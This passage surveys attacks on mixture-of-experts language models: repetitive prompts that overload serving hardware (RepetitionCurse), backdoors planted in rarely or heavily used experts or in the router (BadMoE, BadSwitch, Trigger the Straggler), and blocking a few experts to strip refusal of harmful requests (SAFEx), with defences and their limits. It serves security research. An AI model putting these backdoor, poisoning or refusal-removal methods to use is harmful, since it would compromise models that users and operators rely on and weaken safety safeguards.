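According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek's own servers for V3 use 32 processors working together to read prompts, each holding eight of a layer's 256 routed experts plus a copy of one more. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that DeepSeek uses 144 processors to write answers, with two routed experts on each.

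Ordinary text already causes a good deal of waiting. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ISER-MoE*, recorded where tokens went while DeepSeek-V4-Pro read prompts on eight processors. Averaged over the layers, the busiest processor had between 1.40 and 1.45 times the mean load on four kinds of text, and 1.69 times on grade-school maths problems. On random tokens the figure was 2.00, higher than on any of the real text. If R is this ratio, the time for one layer was roughly

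$$513 + 1051R \text{ microseconds}$$

A rise in R from 1.4 to 2.0 therefore lengthens a layer by about a third.

Spreading a layer over more processors makes the load less even, because each processor holds fewer experts and its busy ones are less likely to be offset by quiet ones. *A Per-Step Load-Balancing Engine for Expert-Parallel MoE Serving* (Li, Wang and So, 2026) reports that while Qwen3-30B-A3B generated answers, the mean load was 42 per cent of the busiest processor's load with 16 processors and 24 per cent with 64. With 64 processors, about three quarters of the processor time reserved for the experts went unused.

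The worst case is simple to calculate. Suppose N experts are spread evenly over D processors, and every token selects the same K experts. A processor holds N/D experts, so it can receive each token at most min(K, N/D) times. With an even load, it would receive each token K/D times on average. The ratio between the two is

$$\frac{\min(K,\;N/D)}{K/D}$$

which is the same as the smaller of D and N/K. With Mixtral on eight processors, each processor holds one expert. The busiest receives every token once instead of a quarter of them, so the ratio is 4. With 256 experts on 32 processors and K = 8, each processor holds eight experts. If every token selects the eight on one processor, that processor does all the work and the ratio is 32.

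DeepSeek-V4-Pro on eight processors has a worst-case ratio of 8. If the formula from Peng and colleagues still held at that ratio, a layer would take 4.5 times as long as it would at a ratio of 1.4.

This overload matters most while a model reads prompts, when thousands of tokens pass through each layer together. When the model writes, each request adds only one token at a time, and loading the experts' weights can take longer than computing with them. Oncescu and colleagues calculate that 16 tokens with evenly spread choices would need 82 of the 128 experts in a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B. If all 16 chose the same eight experts, a single processor would load only those eight. Concentrated routing could therefore make writing faster when there is one processor and few requests.

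### RepetitionCurse

RepetitionCurse, an attack presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, slows a server with highly repetitive text. The attacker needs no access to the model's weights or the router's scores.

The attack works because repetition makes the hidden states at different positions very similar, even after attention has added context. The router therefore sends nearly all the tokens to the same experts. Balancing the load during training does not prevent this.

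The researchers ran 13 models with vLLM, a widely used serving program, and measured the time to first token, which is how long a user waits for the answer to begin. When all the requests on an eight-processor server were attack prompts, this time rose by 20 to 148 per cent. The table gives results for six models. A slowdown of 2 means the work took twice as long as with ordinary requests.

| Model on eight processors | Worst-case load ratio | Slowdown of expert layers, all attack prompts | Slowdown to first token, all attack prompts | Slowdown to first token, half attack prompts |
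|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4 | 2.68 | 2.48 | 1.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8 | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.50 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 8 | 1.95 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 | 1.89 | 1.22 | 1.12 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 1.46 | 1.20 | 1.08 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 | 1.35 | 1.22 | 1.07 |

The last column matters most to other customers, because their requests share a batch with the attacker's and wait equally long. Their wait rose by 7 to 65 per cent across all 13 models. When a batch contains only attack prompts, the queue moves more slowly, so customers in later batches wait longer.

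Most of the slowdowns are far below the worst-case ratio. That ratio requires all the selected experts to be on the same processor, and the attacker does not control where they are. If the eight experts that a token selects in Qwen3-30B-A3B were scattered at random over eight processors, the busiest would usually hold two or three of them. Ordinary requests also load the processors unevenly, so the measured increase is smaller than it would be against a perfectly even load. Attention and other work take the same time as before, so the wait for the first token grows by a smaller percentage than the time spent in the experts.

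The effect grows with the number of processors. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the time to first token rose by 22 per cent on eight processors, 76 per cent on 16 and 115 per cent on 32. The largest services, which spread a layer over the most processors, may therefore be more exposed than these eight-processor results suggest.

The researchers also estimated how the slowdown would affect a service that normally starts 99 per cent of its answers within a promised time, assuming that waiting times follow a log-normal distribution. With the slowdown they measured for Mixtral, that share would fall to 86.4 or 96.2 per cent, depending on how much the requests varied in length. With the smaller slowdown for Qwen3-30B-A3B, it would fall to 98.0 or 98.6 per cent.

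According to the abstract of the paper's first version, the attack increased Mixtral's end-to-end latency by a factor of 3.063. In the revised version, the same number is the lower end of a confidence interval for the increase in time to first token in a test of commercial services. The researchers sent 100 attack prompts and 100 normal ones to each of eight models, at a low rate to avoid disrupting the services. The lower ends of the intervals ranged from 1.5 to 4.7.

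These tests show that repetitive prompts were slow on the services, but they do not establish why. Mixtral took an average of 25.8 seconds to start answering an attack prompt, nearly five times the 5.3 seconds it took for a normal one. Its busiest processor can have at most four times an even share of the work, and only part of the waiting time depends on that, so something else, such as variation in the network or in other customers' traffic, probably contributed. The tests also measured only the attacker's wait, so they do not show how much the attack delayed other customers.

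To find out how many models might be affected, the researchers surveyed the configurations of 139 mixture-of-experts models with more than 1,000 downloads each on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Nearly 55 per cent used Mixtral's architecture, 14 per cent DeepSeek-V3's and 6 per cent Qwen3's. Mixtral slowed down the most, but its share of the models may overstate how widely it is used, because many of its variants had few downloads. They averaged about 9,800, compared with 326,000 for the Qwen3 models, so the eight Qwen3 models together had about three and a half times as many downloads as the 76 based on Mixtral. The survey also covers what people publish and download, which is little evidence of how many processors an operator uses for each layer.

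### Defences and their limits

The most reliable way to limit the damage is to spread each layer over fewer processors. The worst-case ratio cannot exceed the number of processors, so with two it is at most 2. In the RepetitionCurse tests, Mixtral's time to first token rose by 23 per cent on two processors, 75 per cent on four and 148 per cent on eight. But with fewer processors, each has to hold more experts, and the largest models do not fit on a few processors. Operators would also lose some of the speed that more processors provide.

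An operator can instead keep the same number of processors and change which experts each one holds. RepetitionCurse identified the experts that repetitive text tends to reach and placed them on different processors. On 16 processors, this lowered the paper's measure of overload by 36.7 per cent for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. It had no effect on Llama 4 Scout, which selects one routed expert per token. If all tokens select the same expert, the processor holding it gets all the work, wherever the expert is placed.

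The placement programs that operators already use were less effective against the attack. *CRAFT* (2026) describes one of them, DeepSeek's Expert Parallelism Load Balancer (EPLB), as widely adopted. EPLB records how busy each expert has been, puts busy experts on the same processors as quiet ones, and makes extra copies of the busiest. *RepetitionCurse* tested it with Qwen3-30B-A3B on 32 processors. The overload score was 0.38 when EPLB had seen only ordinary requests and 0.33 after it had also seen attack prompts. The paper's own placement method lowered the score to 0.25. Repetitive text often overloads different experts from the ones ordinary text uses most, so a record of ordinary traffic is a poor guide to which experts an attack will overload.

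This approach is also slow to respond. Moving experts between processors takes too long to do for every batch, and DeepSeek adjusts its copies about every ten minutes, so a short attack could be over before the next adjustment.

Copies of an overloaded expert can share its work, but only if the server divides the tokens well between them. According to Li, Wang and So, vLLM chooses a copy by the token's position in the batch, and SGLang, another serving program, chooses one at random, so neither choice depends on how busy the processors are. If an overloaded expert had two copies, each would get about half of the expert's tokens, even if one were on a processor that was already busy.

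Placing experts according to past traffic and dividing work between their copies in fixed shares can make the imbalance worse, even without an attack. Li, Wang and So simulated a group of 64 processors using recorded routing. With no balancing, the mean load was 24 per cent of the busiest processor's load. With this placement and fixed shares, it fell to 21 per cent, because copies of the two busiest experts ended up on the same processor. Recalculating the shares at every step would have raised it to 29 per cent. Using the same shares for just one extra step lost between 62 and 91.6 per cent of the benefit, so the calculation has to be repeated constantly. An exact calculation takes about 100 microseconds per layer, which can be more time than it saves, so Li, Wang and So propose a faster approximate method.

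Peng and colleagues at NVIDIA go further and copy busy experts afresh at every layer. Their system sends the copies while the processors are computing the shared expert. When they replayed recorded traffic, the system removed 98 to 99 per cent of the excess load. On eight real processors, DeepSeek-V4-Pro processed maths prompts 17.4 per cent faster and prompts from software agents 7.2 per cent faster. They have submitted the method to TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving software, where it is still under review.

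This looks like the most promising defense against RepetitionCurse, because it reacts to the actual tokens in each batch. However, the evaluation used ordinary workloads, and an attack might reach the system's limits. By default, a processor can send out copies of at most four of its experts in each layer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro selects six per token. If all six were on one processor, two would have to stay there, and that processor would still have about 2.7 times an even share of the work. That is much better than the worst case of 8 times, and an attacker could not easily cause even this imbalance.

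Finally, an operator could reject repetitive prompts before they reach the model. RepetitionCurse used a small language model, Llama-3-8B, to measure the perplexity of different texts, which is lower when text is more predictable. At 2,048 tokens, the average perplexity was 10.4 for natural text, 4.0 for program code and 1.08 for attack prompts. The paper considers a filter impractical because a strict threshold would also reject legitimate code, and running a second model on every request takes time and memory.

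The first objection is weaker than they suggest. At every length they tested, code had an average perplexity of at least 3.8 and attack prompts at most 1.98, so a threshold between the two would separate the averages. Some individual files, such as long tables or logs, may still fall below it. The extra computation needed to run a second model is a stronger objection, though a simple check for repeated text might catch many of the same prompts. Either filter would detect only this form of the attack, and less obviously repetitive text might also concentrate the load.

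## Backdoors planted in underused experts

An attacker can overload a server with text alone. Someone who alters a model and redistributes it can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase. The attacker wants the model to behave normally without the trigger so that users notice nothing. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended.

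Rarely used experts look like a good place to hide a backdoor. If an expert seldom runs on ordinary text, an attacker can change it a great deal without affecting many ordinary answers. Such an expert also learns little from ordinary text, so fine-tuning the model on clean data might leave the backdoor almost untouched.

The attacker still needs a way to make the expert run on demand. *BADMOE* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack that does this and tests it on three open-weight models.

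### How BadMoE works

The attacker runs the model on clean examples of one task, such as classifying film reviews, and picks experts in one layer that process few tokens. The attacker then searches for a short trigger that makes the unmodified router select those experts. Finally, the attacker fine-tunes the chosen experts and the model's attention modules on a mix of clean examples and examples that contain the trigger and are paired with the attacker's preferred answer.

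After releasing the model, the attacker can only send it text, or wait for others to send text that contains the trigger. The scenario is realistic enough, because earlier research cited by Wang and colleagues found a probable backdoor in a transformer model on Hugging Face.

They also derive a limit on what the altered experts can do. Let $m(x)$ be the total gate weight that the altered experts receive on token x, and let $\Gamma(x)$ be the most that fine-tuning has changed the output of any one of them. The direct change in the layer's output is then at most

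$$\lVert \Delta y(x) \rVert \le \Gamma(x)\, m(x)$$

Suppose fine-tuning has changed each altered expert's output by at most 5 units. If the altered experts receive 10% of the gate weight, the layer's output changes by at most 0.5 units. If the trigger raises their share to 60%, the change can reach 3 units. A low gate weight therefore limits the damage on ordinary text, but a high one does not guarantee that the model gives the attacker's answer. The bound covers only the experts' direct effect in one layer. It leaves out the altered attention modules, which can change the hidden states that the experts and the router receive.

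The table shows how often the altered experts ran in models with a backdoor that makes them insult the user. The figures are averages over all the tokens of 500 prompts, with and without the trigger. The trigger is only two tokens long, so even a strong effect on those tokens raises the average slightly.

| Model | Altered expert | Even share of tokens (K/N) | Usage, clean prompts | Usage, triggered prompts |
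|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 5 | 25% | 19.6% | 22.8% |
| Mixtral | 7 | 25% | 22.4% | 21.0% |
| OLMoE | 7 | 12.5% | 1.9% | 7.8% |
| OLMoE | 14 | 12.5% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 22 | 9.4% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 45 | 9.4% | 3.0% | 7.6% |

Each altered expert in Mixtral ran on about a fifth of ordinary tokens, so these experts were hardly idle. Mixtral has only eight experts in a layer and may not have any that are rarely used on this task. The altered experts in the other two models were closer to idle. In OLMoE, the two altered experts supplied 0.5 per cent of the routed experts' output on clean prompts and 4.2 per cent on triggered ones. Part of this rise came from larger outputs rather than more frequent selection. When expert 7 ran, its output was about five times as large on triggered prompts as on clean ones.

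Wang and colleagues report that after fine-tuning, the trigger reached an altered expert on every input they tested. This is a weak test for Mixtral, because it counts a success whenever at least one of the trigger's two tokens goes to at least one of the two altered experts. With random routing, that would happen about 71 per cent of the time in Mixtral and about 42 per cent of the time in OLMoE.

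### Success without any defence

The main experiments covered six tasks. In four of them, the model classified text, and the trigger was meant to force a fixed label, such as "Positive" for a negative film review. In the other two, it answered instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and the trigger was meant to produce either an insult or a refusal. The attacker altered two experts in one layer and put the trigger into 1 per cent of the training examples. Wang and colleagues ran each of these experiments with three random seeds.

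They compared BadMoE with four earlier attacks that use fixed triggers, such as a rare phrase or a mention of the current year. The table gives the average success rates, in per cent, of BadMoE and the best of these four in each case.

| Task | Mixtral, BadMoE | Mixtral, best fixed trigger | OLMoE, BadMoE | OLMoE, best fixed trigger | DeepSeek-MoE, BadMoE | DeepSeek-MoE, best fixed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
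| Film reviews (SST-2) | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 98.3 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| News topics (AGNews) | 99.6 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 91.1 |
| Emotions on Twitter | 61.6 | 58.9 | 76.3 | 53.8 | 92.6 | 90.3 |
| Insults | 97.8 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 96.7 | 98.8 | 90.8 |
| Refusals | 99.7 | 96.0 | 99.3 | 98.0 | 99.7 | 98.8 |

In 15 of the 18 cases, the best fixed trigger came within four points of BadMoE or beat it. Picking the best of four after seeing the results favours the older attacks, and none of them matched BadMoE in every case. The Twitter results also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 18 points for BadMoE on Mixtral. Still, an attacker would gain little by searching for a special trigger if the victims use no defences.

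The backdoors had little effect when the trigger was absent. The backdoored models' classification accuracy was at most one point below that of models fine-tuned on the same data without the poisoned examples. Wang and colleagues also gave the three models backdoored to insult users 2,464 inputs without the trigger, including code, long documents and text in 15 languages. The DeepSeek model produced the insult once, and the other two never did. OLMoE did slightly worse on tests of general knowledge and programming with the backdoor than without it, solving 22 of 164 programming problems instead of 24.

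### Whether the experts need to be underused

If underuse made experts better hosts for a backdoor, the attack should succeed less often when the attacker picks busier ones. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing only how they chose the two experts. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the standard deviation over three seeds.

| Experts chosen | Insults, Mixtral | Insults, OLMoE | News topics, Mixtral | News topics, OLMoE |
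|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least used | 97.8 ± 2.3 | 99.5 ± 0.5 | 99.6 ± 0.7 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| Middle of the ranking | 96.2 ± 3.2 | 74.7 ± 8.4 | 97.6 ± 1.4 | 91.9 ± 4.0 |
| Most used | 84.5 ± 5.3 | 94.7 ± 2.1 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 97.2 ± 4.0 |
| Random | 80.8 ± 16.8 | 95.3 ± 2.5 | 97.7 ± 1.6 | 98.4 ± 0.9 |

The least used experts did best in three columns out of four. On insults in Mixtral, they beat the busiest experts by 13 points, a larger gap than the variation between seeds would suggest. But results did not worsen steadily with use. In OLMoE, backdoors worked much less well in experts in the middle of the ranking than in the busiest ones, which the idle-capacity argument does not predict. On news topics in Mixtral, the busiest experts reached 100 per cent.

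These tests do not support the other half of the argument, that changes to idle experts disturb ordinary behaviour less. A language model graded the answers to clean instructions from 1 to 10. Mixtral scored 5.90 after the attacker altered its busiest experts and 5.91 after changes to its least used ones. OLMoE scored 5.48 and 5.42, respectively. Accuracy on news topics differed by less than one point in either model.

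A further experiment shows that it matters little whether the experts are unused in general. Wang and colleagues looked for experts in OLMoE that rarely ran on Alpaca but often ran on SAMSum, a dataset of chat conversations for the model to summarise. They chose two. One had a usage of 0.04 on Alpaca and 0.72 on SAMSum, where it was the busiest expert in the layer. The other had a usage of 0.10 on Alpaca and 0.55 on SAMSum. Both were task-underused on Alpaca but far from dead. After the attack, the trigger worked on 499 of 500 Alpaca prompts. The model's summaries scored 35.07 on a measure of word overlap with human summaries, compared with 34.89 without the backdoor.

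So the altered expert ran on nearly three quarters of the tokens in those conversations and did no visible harm, probably because fine-tuning trained the experts to respond to the trigger and process most other text as before. That would preserve ordinary behaviour however often an expert is used.

### What carries the backdoor

The comparison with fixed triggers is also evidence about where the backdoor is. To make the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues let the older attacks train the same experts and attention modules as BadMoE, so only the trigger differed. The fixed triggers were not designed to reach the altered experts, yet they worked nearly as well as BadMoE's. For insults in OLMoE, one fixed trigger succeeded 94.8 per cent of the time when the attacker trained only the selected experts and the attention modules, and 100 per cent when it trained all the experts.

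An expert that runs on at most 2 per cent of tokens is unlikely to receive a particular fixed phrase by chance. The trained attention modules must therefore have helped, either by producing the attacker's answer themselves or by changing the hidden states so that the router sent the phrase to the altered experts.

With BadMoE's own triggers, the altered experts are necessary for the backdoor to work. Wang and colleagues tested three backdoored models that produced the insult on 196 to 199 of 200 triggered prompts. When they restored the original weights in the two altered experts, success fell to 0 of 200 in all three models. Switching off the two experts' outputs had the same effect. When they did either to two other experts, success stayed at 196 or higher.

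However, sending text to the altered experts is not enough to activate the backdoor. When the researchers forced the router to select these experts on clean prompts, at the positions where the trigger would have been, no model produced the insult in 200 attempts. The backdoor seems to require the hidden states that the trigger creates. All of these tests used the altered attention modules, so they do not show whether altered experts alone could carry the backdoor.

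This makes the attack less specific to mixture-of-experts models than its name suggests. The trigger search and the choice of experts depend on the router, but part of the backdoor is probably in the attention layers, which dense models also have.

### Backdoors that use busy experts or the router

Zhao, Chen and colleagues presented the BadSwitch attack in *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. BadSwitch selects the experts whose gradients differ most between triggered and clean examples, whether or not they run often. It then restricts triggered text to these experts, while clean text can still go to any expert.

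Half of the training examples contained the trigger, fifty times the share in BadMoE. The attack's success rate ranged from 90 to 100 per cent on classification tasks and from 53 to 100 per cent on writing tasks. The choice of experts seemed to matter in Switch Transformer, where restricting triggered text to randomly chosen experts gave success rates of only 53 and 42 per cent.

Wang and colleagues got very different results when they tried BadSwitch on their own models and tasks. They kept the high share of poisoned examples but let the router choose experts freely once the model was in use, and the success rate never exceeded 16 per cent. They attribute this to the ordinary router not reliably sending triggered text to the experts that learned the backdoor.

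One of Zhao and colleagues' experiments helps to reconcile the two sets of results. It used a Switch Transformer with eight experts per layer. The attack succeeded 87.0 per cent of the time when triggered text could go to all eight experts, and 90.4 per cent when it was restricted to the usual three. The restriction therefore added little, and even that difference may be noise, because tests with apparently identical settings elsewhere in the paper gave success rates as low as 69.9 per cent. The attack is probably less effective when a model learns the backdoor with restricted routing and then runs without the restriction.

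Anyone who operates the model can keep the restriction in place, so BadSwitch suits a dishonest operator better than a redistributor, whose victims run the model with their own software. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an operator, a company whose review-writing assistant secretly favours paying clients. But that company could change the answers with ordinary code, without training a backdoor.

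Image models show more clearly how a backdoor can depend on heavily used routes. Many sparse image classifiers divide a picture into patches and process only those that the router scores highly, so a trigger in the corner may never reach an expert. In *BadPatches*, te Lintelo, Chan and Picek (2025) placed small triggers in the patches most likely to show the main object, since routers tend to favour these. With 0.05 per cent of the training pictures poisoned, the attack succeeded 84.5 per cent of the time in the V-MoE model, compared with 1.6 per cent for a square of the same total area in the corner.

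The backdoor also survived a defence that removes neurons which stay inactive on clean pictures. Removing 10 to 30 per cent of the neurons lowered its success rate from 93.3 per cent to no less than 91.5. Fine-tuning on clean pictures afterwards reduced the rate to between 31 and 35 per cent, while the corner trigger's rate fell from 63.6 per cent to about 4. Te Lintelo and colleagues attribute this to the trigger sharing experts with the ordinary features of the picture, which makes it hard to remove one without the other. If they are right, placing a backdoor in frequently used experts can also protect it.

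An attacker can also alter only the router. In *Trigger the Straggler*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a backdoor of this kind that slows the server instead of changing the answers. A trigger at the start of a request makes the router send the rest of the text to experts on a single processor, so the other processors have to wait. They describe BadMoE as altering the router too, but the revised version of that attack keeps the router frozen.

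In three models, between 92.3 and 95.6 per cent of the expert selections on triggered text went to the experts the attacker had chosen. On ordinary text, the share stayed within about one percentage point of the original model's. With Mixtral on four processors, the 99th-percentile waiting time rose by 43 per cent, and the server processed 14 per cent less text. In the RepetitionCurse tests, repetitive prompts slowed Mixtral's first token by 75 per cent on four processors without any change to the weights, although the two groups measured delay differently. The backdoor's advantage is that the attacker's text need not look repetitive, but it works only if the operator keeps the experts on the processors the attacker expected.

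A careful user could also notice the altered router's effect on Mixtral's perplexity, which rose from 9.10 to 12.20 on ordinary web text, even though the model's scores on two multiple-choice tests fell by less than half a point.

### General-purpose defences

Wang and colleagues tested BadMoE against seven defences from research on dense models. The table shows six of them, applied to the version of Mixtral that insults users. The last three columns show older attacks, whose triggers were a rare phrase, a topic word and a mention of the current year. The figures are success rates in per cent from a single seed.

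| Defence | BadMoE | Rare phrase | Topic word | Current year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 97.5 | 96.5 | 99.0 |
| ONION, which deletes words that make the text less predictable | 96.0 | 36.5 | 46.5 | 67.0 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 98.5 | 90.0 | 76.0 | 86.5 |
| General-purpose pruning | 85.5 | 82.0 | 19.5 | 11.0 |
| Storing the weights at lower precision | 99.0 | 97.5 | 98.5 | 99.0 |
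| A different way of sampling the answer | 98.0 | 94.5 | 95.5 | 98.0 |
| CROW, fine-tuning for consistency inside the model | 81.5 | 34.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 |

BadMoE does have an advantage here. After CROW, the most effective of these defences, the backdoor still worked on four prompts in five, and the quality score of clean answers fell from 5.89 to 5.31. In a longer test, the attack still succeeded 92.5 per cent of the time after three rounds of fine-tuning on 4,000 clean examples. The seventh defence, a scanner called BAIT, missed every backdoored model because they all scored below its alarm threshold. A lower threshold would not have helped with OLMoE, because the clean versions scored higher than the backdoored ones.

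Wang and colleagues argue that the backdoor resists fine-tuning and pruning because the altered experts are rarely used, so clean training updates them less. This explanation is reasonable for OLMoE, but the results in the table come from Mixtral, where the two experts ran on about 20 and 22 per cent of clean tokens and so would have received nearly as much training as an average expert. The older attacks also trained these same experts, yet several of those attacks were much easier to remove. The trigger seems to matter more than the experts' usage, though it is not clear why a different trigger would make a backdoor harder to train away.

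A backdoor's resistance to ONION, a filter for odd words, comes from the wording of the trigger and has little to do with where the attacker puts the backdoor. The BadMoE search favours triggers that read fairly naturally, so ONION often misses them. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues tested these optimised triggers and fixed triggers, training either all the experts or only the selected ones. On Mixtral, ONION lowered the success of the fixed trigger by about 60 points in both cases. It lowered the success of the optimised trigger by 3 points when all the experts were trained and by 1 point when only the selected ones were. On OLMoE, the optimised trigger lost 17 to 19 points and the fixed one lost 57 to 60.

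### Removing rarely used experts or routing around them

A defender can remove the rarely used experts without knowing the trigger or which experts the attacker altered. Wang and colleagues tried this and a milder method, which keeps every expert but stops the router from choosing the least used ones in each layer. For the milder method, they used routing on 100 clean prompts to identify the least used experts, then blocked two of the eight in each Mixtral layer and eight of the 64 in each OLMoE layer.

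| Model | Defence | Attack success | Answer quality (1–10) | Summaries (word overlap) | Product classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | None | 100.0% | 5.89 | 38.2 | 74.8% |
| Mixtral | Pruning | 0.0% | 3.27 | 29.8 | 46.3% |
| Mixtral | Rerouting | 18.0% | 5.30 | 36.0 | 56.3% |
| OLMoE | None | 100.0% | 5.43 | 31.6 | 52.0% |
| OLMoE | Pruning | 0.0% | 2.93 | 5.9 | 24.0% |
| OLMoE | Rerouting | 0.5% | 4.47 | 22.1 | 47.0% |

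Pruning stopped the attack but ruined the models. Wang and colleagues conclude that experts with low usage are not necessarily redundant, which agrees with the pruning research on model compression. But they removed every expert with a usage below 0.25 in Mixtral and below 0.125 in OLMoE. These thresholds equal the average usage, K/N (2/8 and 8/64), so every layer lost all its experts with below-average usage, which is much harsher than removing a few neglected ones. Where a few heavily used experts raise the average, that can be more than half of the experts in the layer. Much of the damage probably comes from this choice of threshold.

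A lower threshold would have caused less harm but might have missed the backdoor. If the defender had removed only experts with less than half an even share, the two altered experts in Mixtral, with shares of about 20 and 22 per cent, would have stayed. The altered experts in OLMoE were used rarely enough that this threshold would have removed them.

Rerouting was a better compromise for OLMoE, though it still lowered the model's score on summaries by nearly a third. On Mixtral, the attack still worked on 18 per cent of prompts after rerouting. The defence may have left one of the two altered experts available, since switching off both had reduced the attack's success to zero. Mixtral's experts are used at fairly similar rates, so 100 prompts may not be enough to rank them reliably.

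Both methods also assume that the attacker has used experts with low usage on the defender's sample. An attacker who expected the defence could choose busier experts instead. In the experiments on expert choice, attacks using the busiest experts had success rates of 84.5 to 100 per cent, and neither defence would have targeted those experts.

A backdoor in the router seems easier to repair. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned only the router of their altered Mixtral on ordinary text, using a balancing loss, without knowing the trigger. When the trigger was present, the share of expert selections going to the target experts fell from 94.5 to 24.3 per cent, close to the original model's 24.5. The repair took 2.8 hours, a third of the time it took to plant the backdoor, but perplexity fell only to 11.15.

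An operator can also detect this attack while it is under way by comparing the load on the busiest processor with the average. This ratio was 1.04 on ordinary text and 3.78 when every request contained the trigger. An alarm set at 1.3 caught the attack when a fifth of requests contained the trigger but missed it at a tenth, when the ratio was 1.21. Other models may need a higher limit. Peng and colleagues measured ratios of 1.40 and above in the layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on ordinary text, so an alarm at 1.3 could go off constantly.

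Load monitoring would not reveal BadMoE, because its trigger reroutes so few tokens. Even when Wang and colleagues put the trigger into each of 800 film reviews, the altered experts ran less often than the median expert in their layer.

### Comparing a model with a trusted copy

A user who has the original model can check a modified version for changes. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of audit on the version of Mixtral with a backdoor for news topics. They measured how much the backdoored model differed from the original on 200 clean prompts, and did the same for a model fine-tuned in the same way but without poisoned examples.

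They report the results as AUROC, the probability that an audit scores a randomly chosen backdoored case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best signal was the size of the experts' outputs, at 0.883. With a strict alarm threshold, it flagged 55 per cent of the prompts on the backdoored model and 1 per cent on the harmless one. Changes in the router's scores and in how often it selected each expert gave 0.427 and 0.494, which is close to chance. This is not surprising, because BadMoE does not change the router's weights. Combining all three signals gave 0.729, worse than output size alone.

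The audit located the two altered experts, which ranked highest by both weight change and output size. Determining whether the changes were malicious was harder, because harmless fine-tuning altered the same experts by about as much. The backdoored model had the larger change in three of six comparisons. Examining individual inputs was even less useful, because the combined signals separated triggered prompts from clean ones with an AUROC of only 0.576.

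A user who has the original weights can also restore the suspicious experts, which stopped the insults completely in the earlier experiment. This discards anything useful that those experts learned in fine-tuning, and it leaves the attention modules altered. Restoring the experts may not always remove a backdoor, because fixed triggers worked well even without steering the router.

Wang and colleagues recommend checking where a model's weights come from, and whether they are intact, before using the model. This is easy when a file is presented as an exact copy of a known model. The user computes a checksum, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and compares it with the one the original developer published. A change to any expert, router or attention module would make the checksums differ, even if that part is rarely used.

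A checksum cannot rule out a backdoor in a model that is supposed to differ from the original, such as a fine-tuned or compressed version. It can confirm that the file is the one its publisher released, but not that the publisher is honest. A user who wants a compressed model can instead download the original developer's weights and compress them. Repeating the fine-tuning requires the publisher's data and enough hardware, so most users of fine-tuned models have to decide whether they trust the publisher.

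## When refusal of harmful requests depends on a few experts

An attacker may want to remove a behaviour, such as the model's refusal to help with harmful requests, rather than plant a backdoor. Developers train refusal mostly after pre-training, using harmful requests paired with answers that decline them. In a sparse model, this training may affect only some of the experts.

Suppose the router sends 60 per cent of the tokens in harmful requests to expert A and 1 per cent to expert B, so that B gets very little safety training. If someone switches A off, or rewords a request so that its tokens go mainly to B, the model may answer it. But attention layers and any shared experts are trained on every token, so refusal does not have to depend on the routed experts alone.

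This risk comes from specialisation, whereas a backdoor in a rarely used expert exploits idle capacity. The experts that support refusal may be among the busiest on harmful requests, and the danger is that no others can take over from them. Balancing the load across all the training text might not help, because harmful requests are only a small part of it.

### What SAFEx measured

*SAFEx* (2025) is the main attempt to measure how few experts refusal depends on. It compares routing on plain harmful requests with routing on jailbreaks, which are the same requests reworded to get past the model's refusal.

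Which experts appear to be used most depends partly on the requests sampled, so the researchers drew many samples, ranked the experts by usage in each, and kept only those that ranked near the top every time. They then split these experts by whether they were used heavily on both plain requests and jailbreaks, or only on plain requests, which the models usually refused. They presumed that the first group detects harmful content and the second controls refusal.

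They then stopped the router from selecting the control group, so the next-ranked experts ran instead. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Routed experts in the model | Experts blocked | Plain requests | Plain requests, experts blocked | Jailbreaks, nothing blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 12 | 93.6 | 71.6 | 45.2 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 1,440 | 5 | 87.4 | 65.0 | 52.0 |
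| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 1,728 | 5 | 85.2 | 64.4 | 52.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 256 | 2 | 70.8 | 51.2 | 47.0 |

Blocking less than 1 per cent of the experts removed about a quarter of each model's refusals. That is a large effect for so few experts, but most refusals remained. Jailbreaks reduced refusal further in every model, and they require no access to the weights.

*SAFEx* also argues that sparse models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks than dense ones. Refusal fell by 48.4 points in Qwen3-30B-A3B and by 27.8 in the dense Qwen3-32B. But the dense model uses about ten times as many parameters on each token, so the difference may have little to do with routing.

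### The missing control

Blocking 12 busy experts might reduce refusal simply because it damages the model. Blocking 12 random experts, or better, 12 equally busy ones, would help check this, but the first version of *SAFEx* did neither. It used random experts only in a separate test, which trained simple classifiers to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by an expert's output. The classifiers worked better on the experts presumed to recognise harm than on random experts nearby. This shows that the presumed experts' outputs carry information about harm, but not that the model uses it to refuse.

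When the researchers selected 15 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B without the repeated sampling and blocked them, refusal fell by only 7 points. So blocking a dozen or so busy experts does not always cause a large drop.

Another weakness is that the control group leaves out harmless requests, although the paper reports that the model routes them in much the same way as plainly worded harmful ones. Some of the blocked experts may therefore handle any plainly worded request.

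### Keeping harmful requests on their original routes

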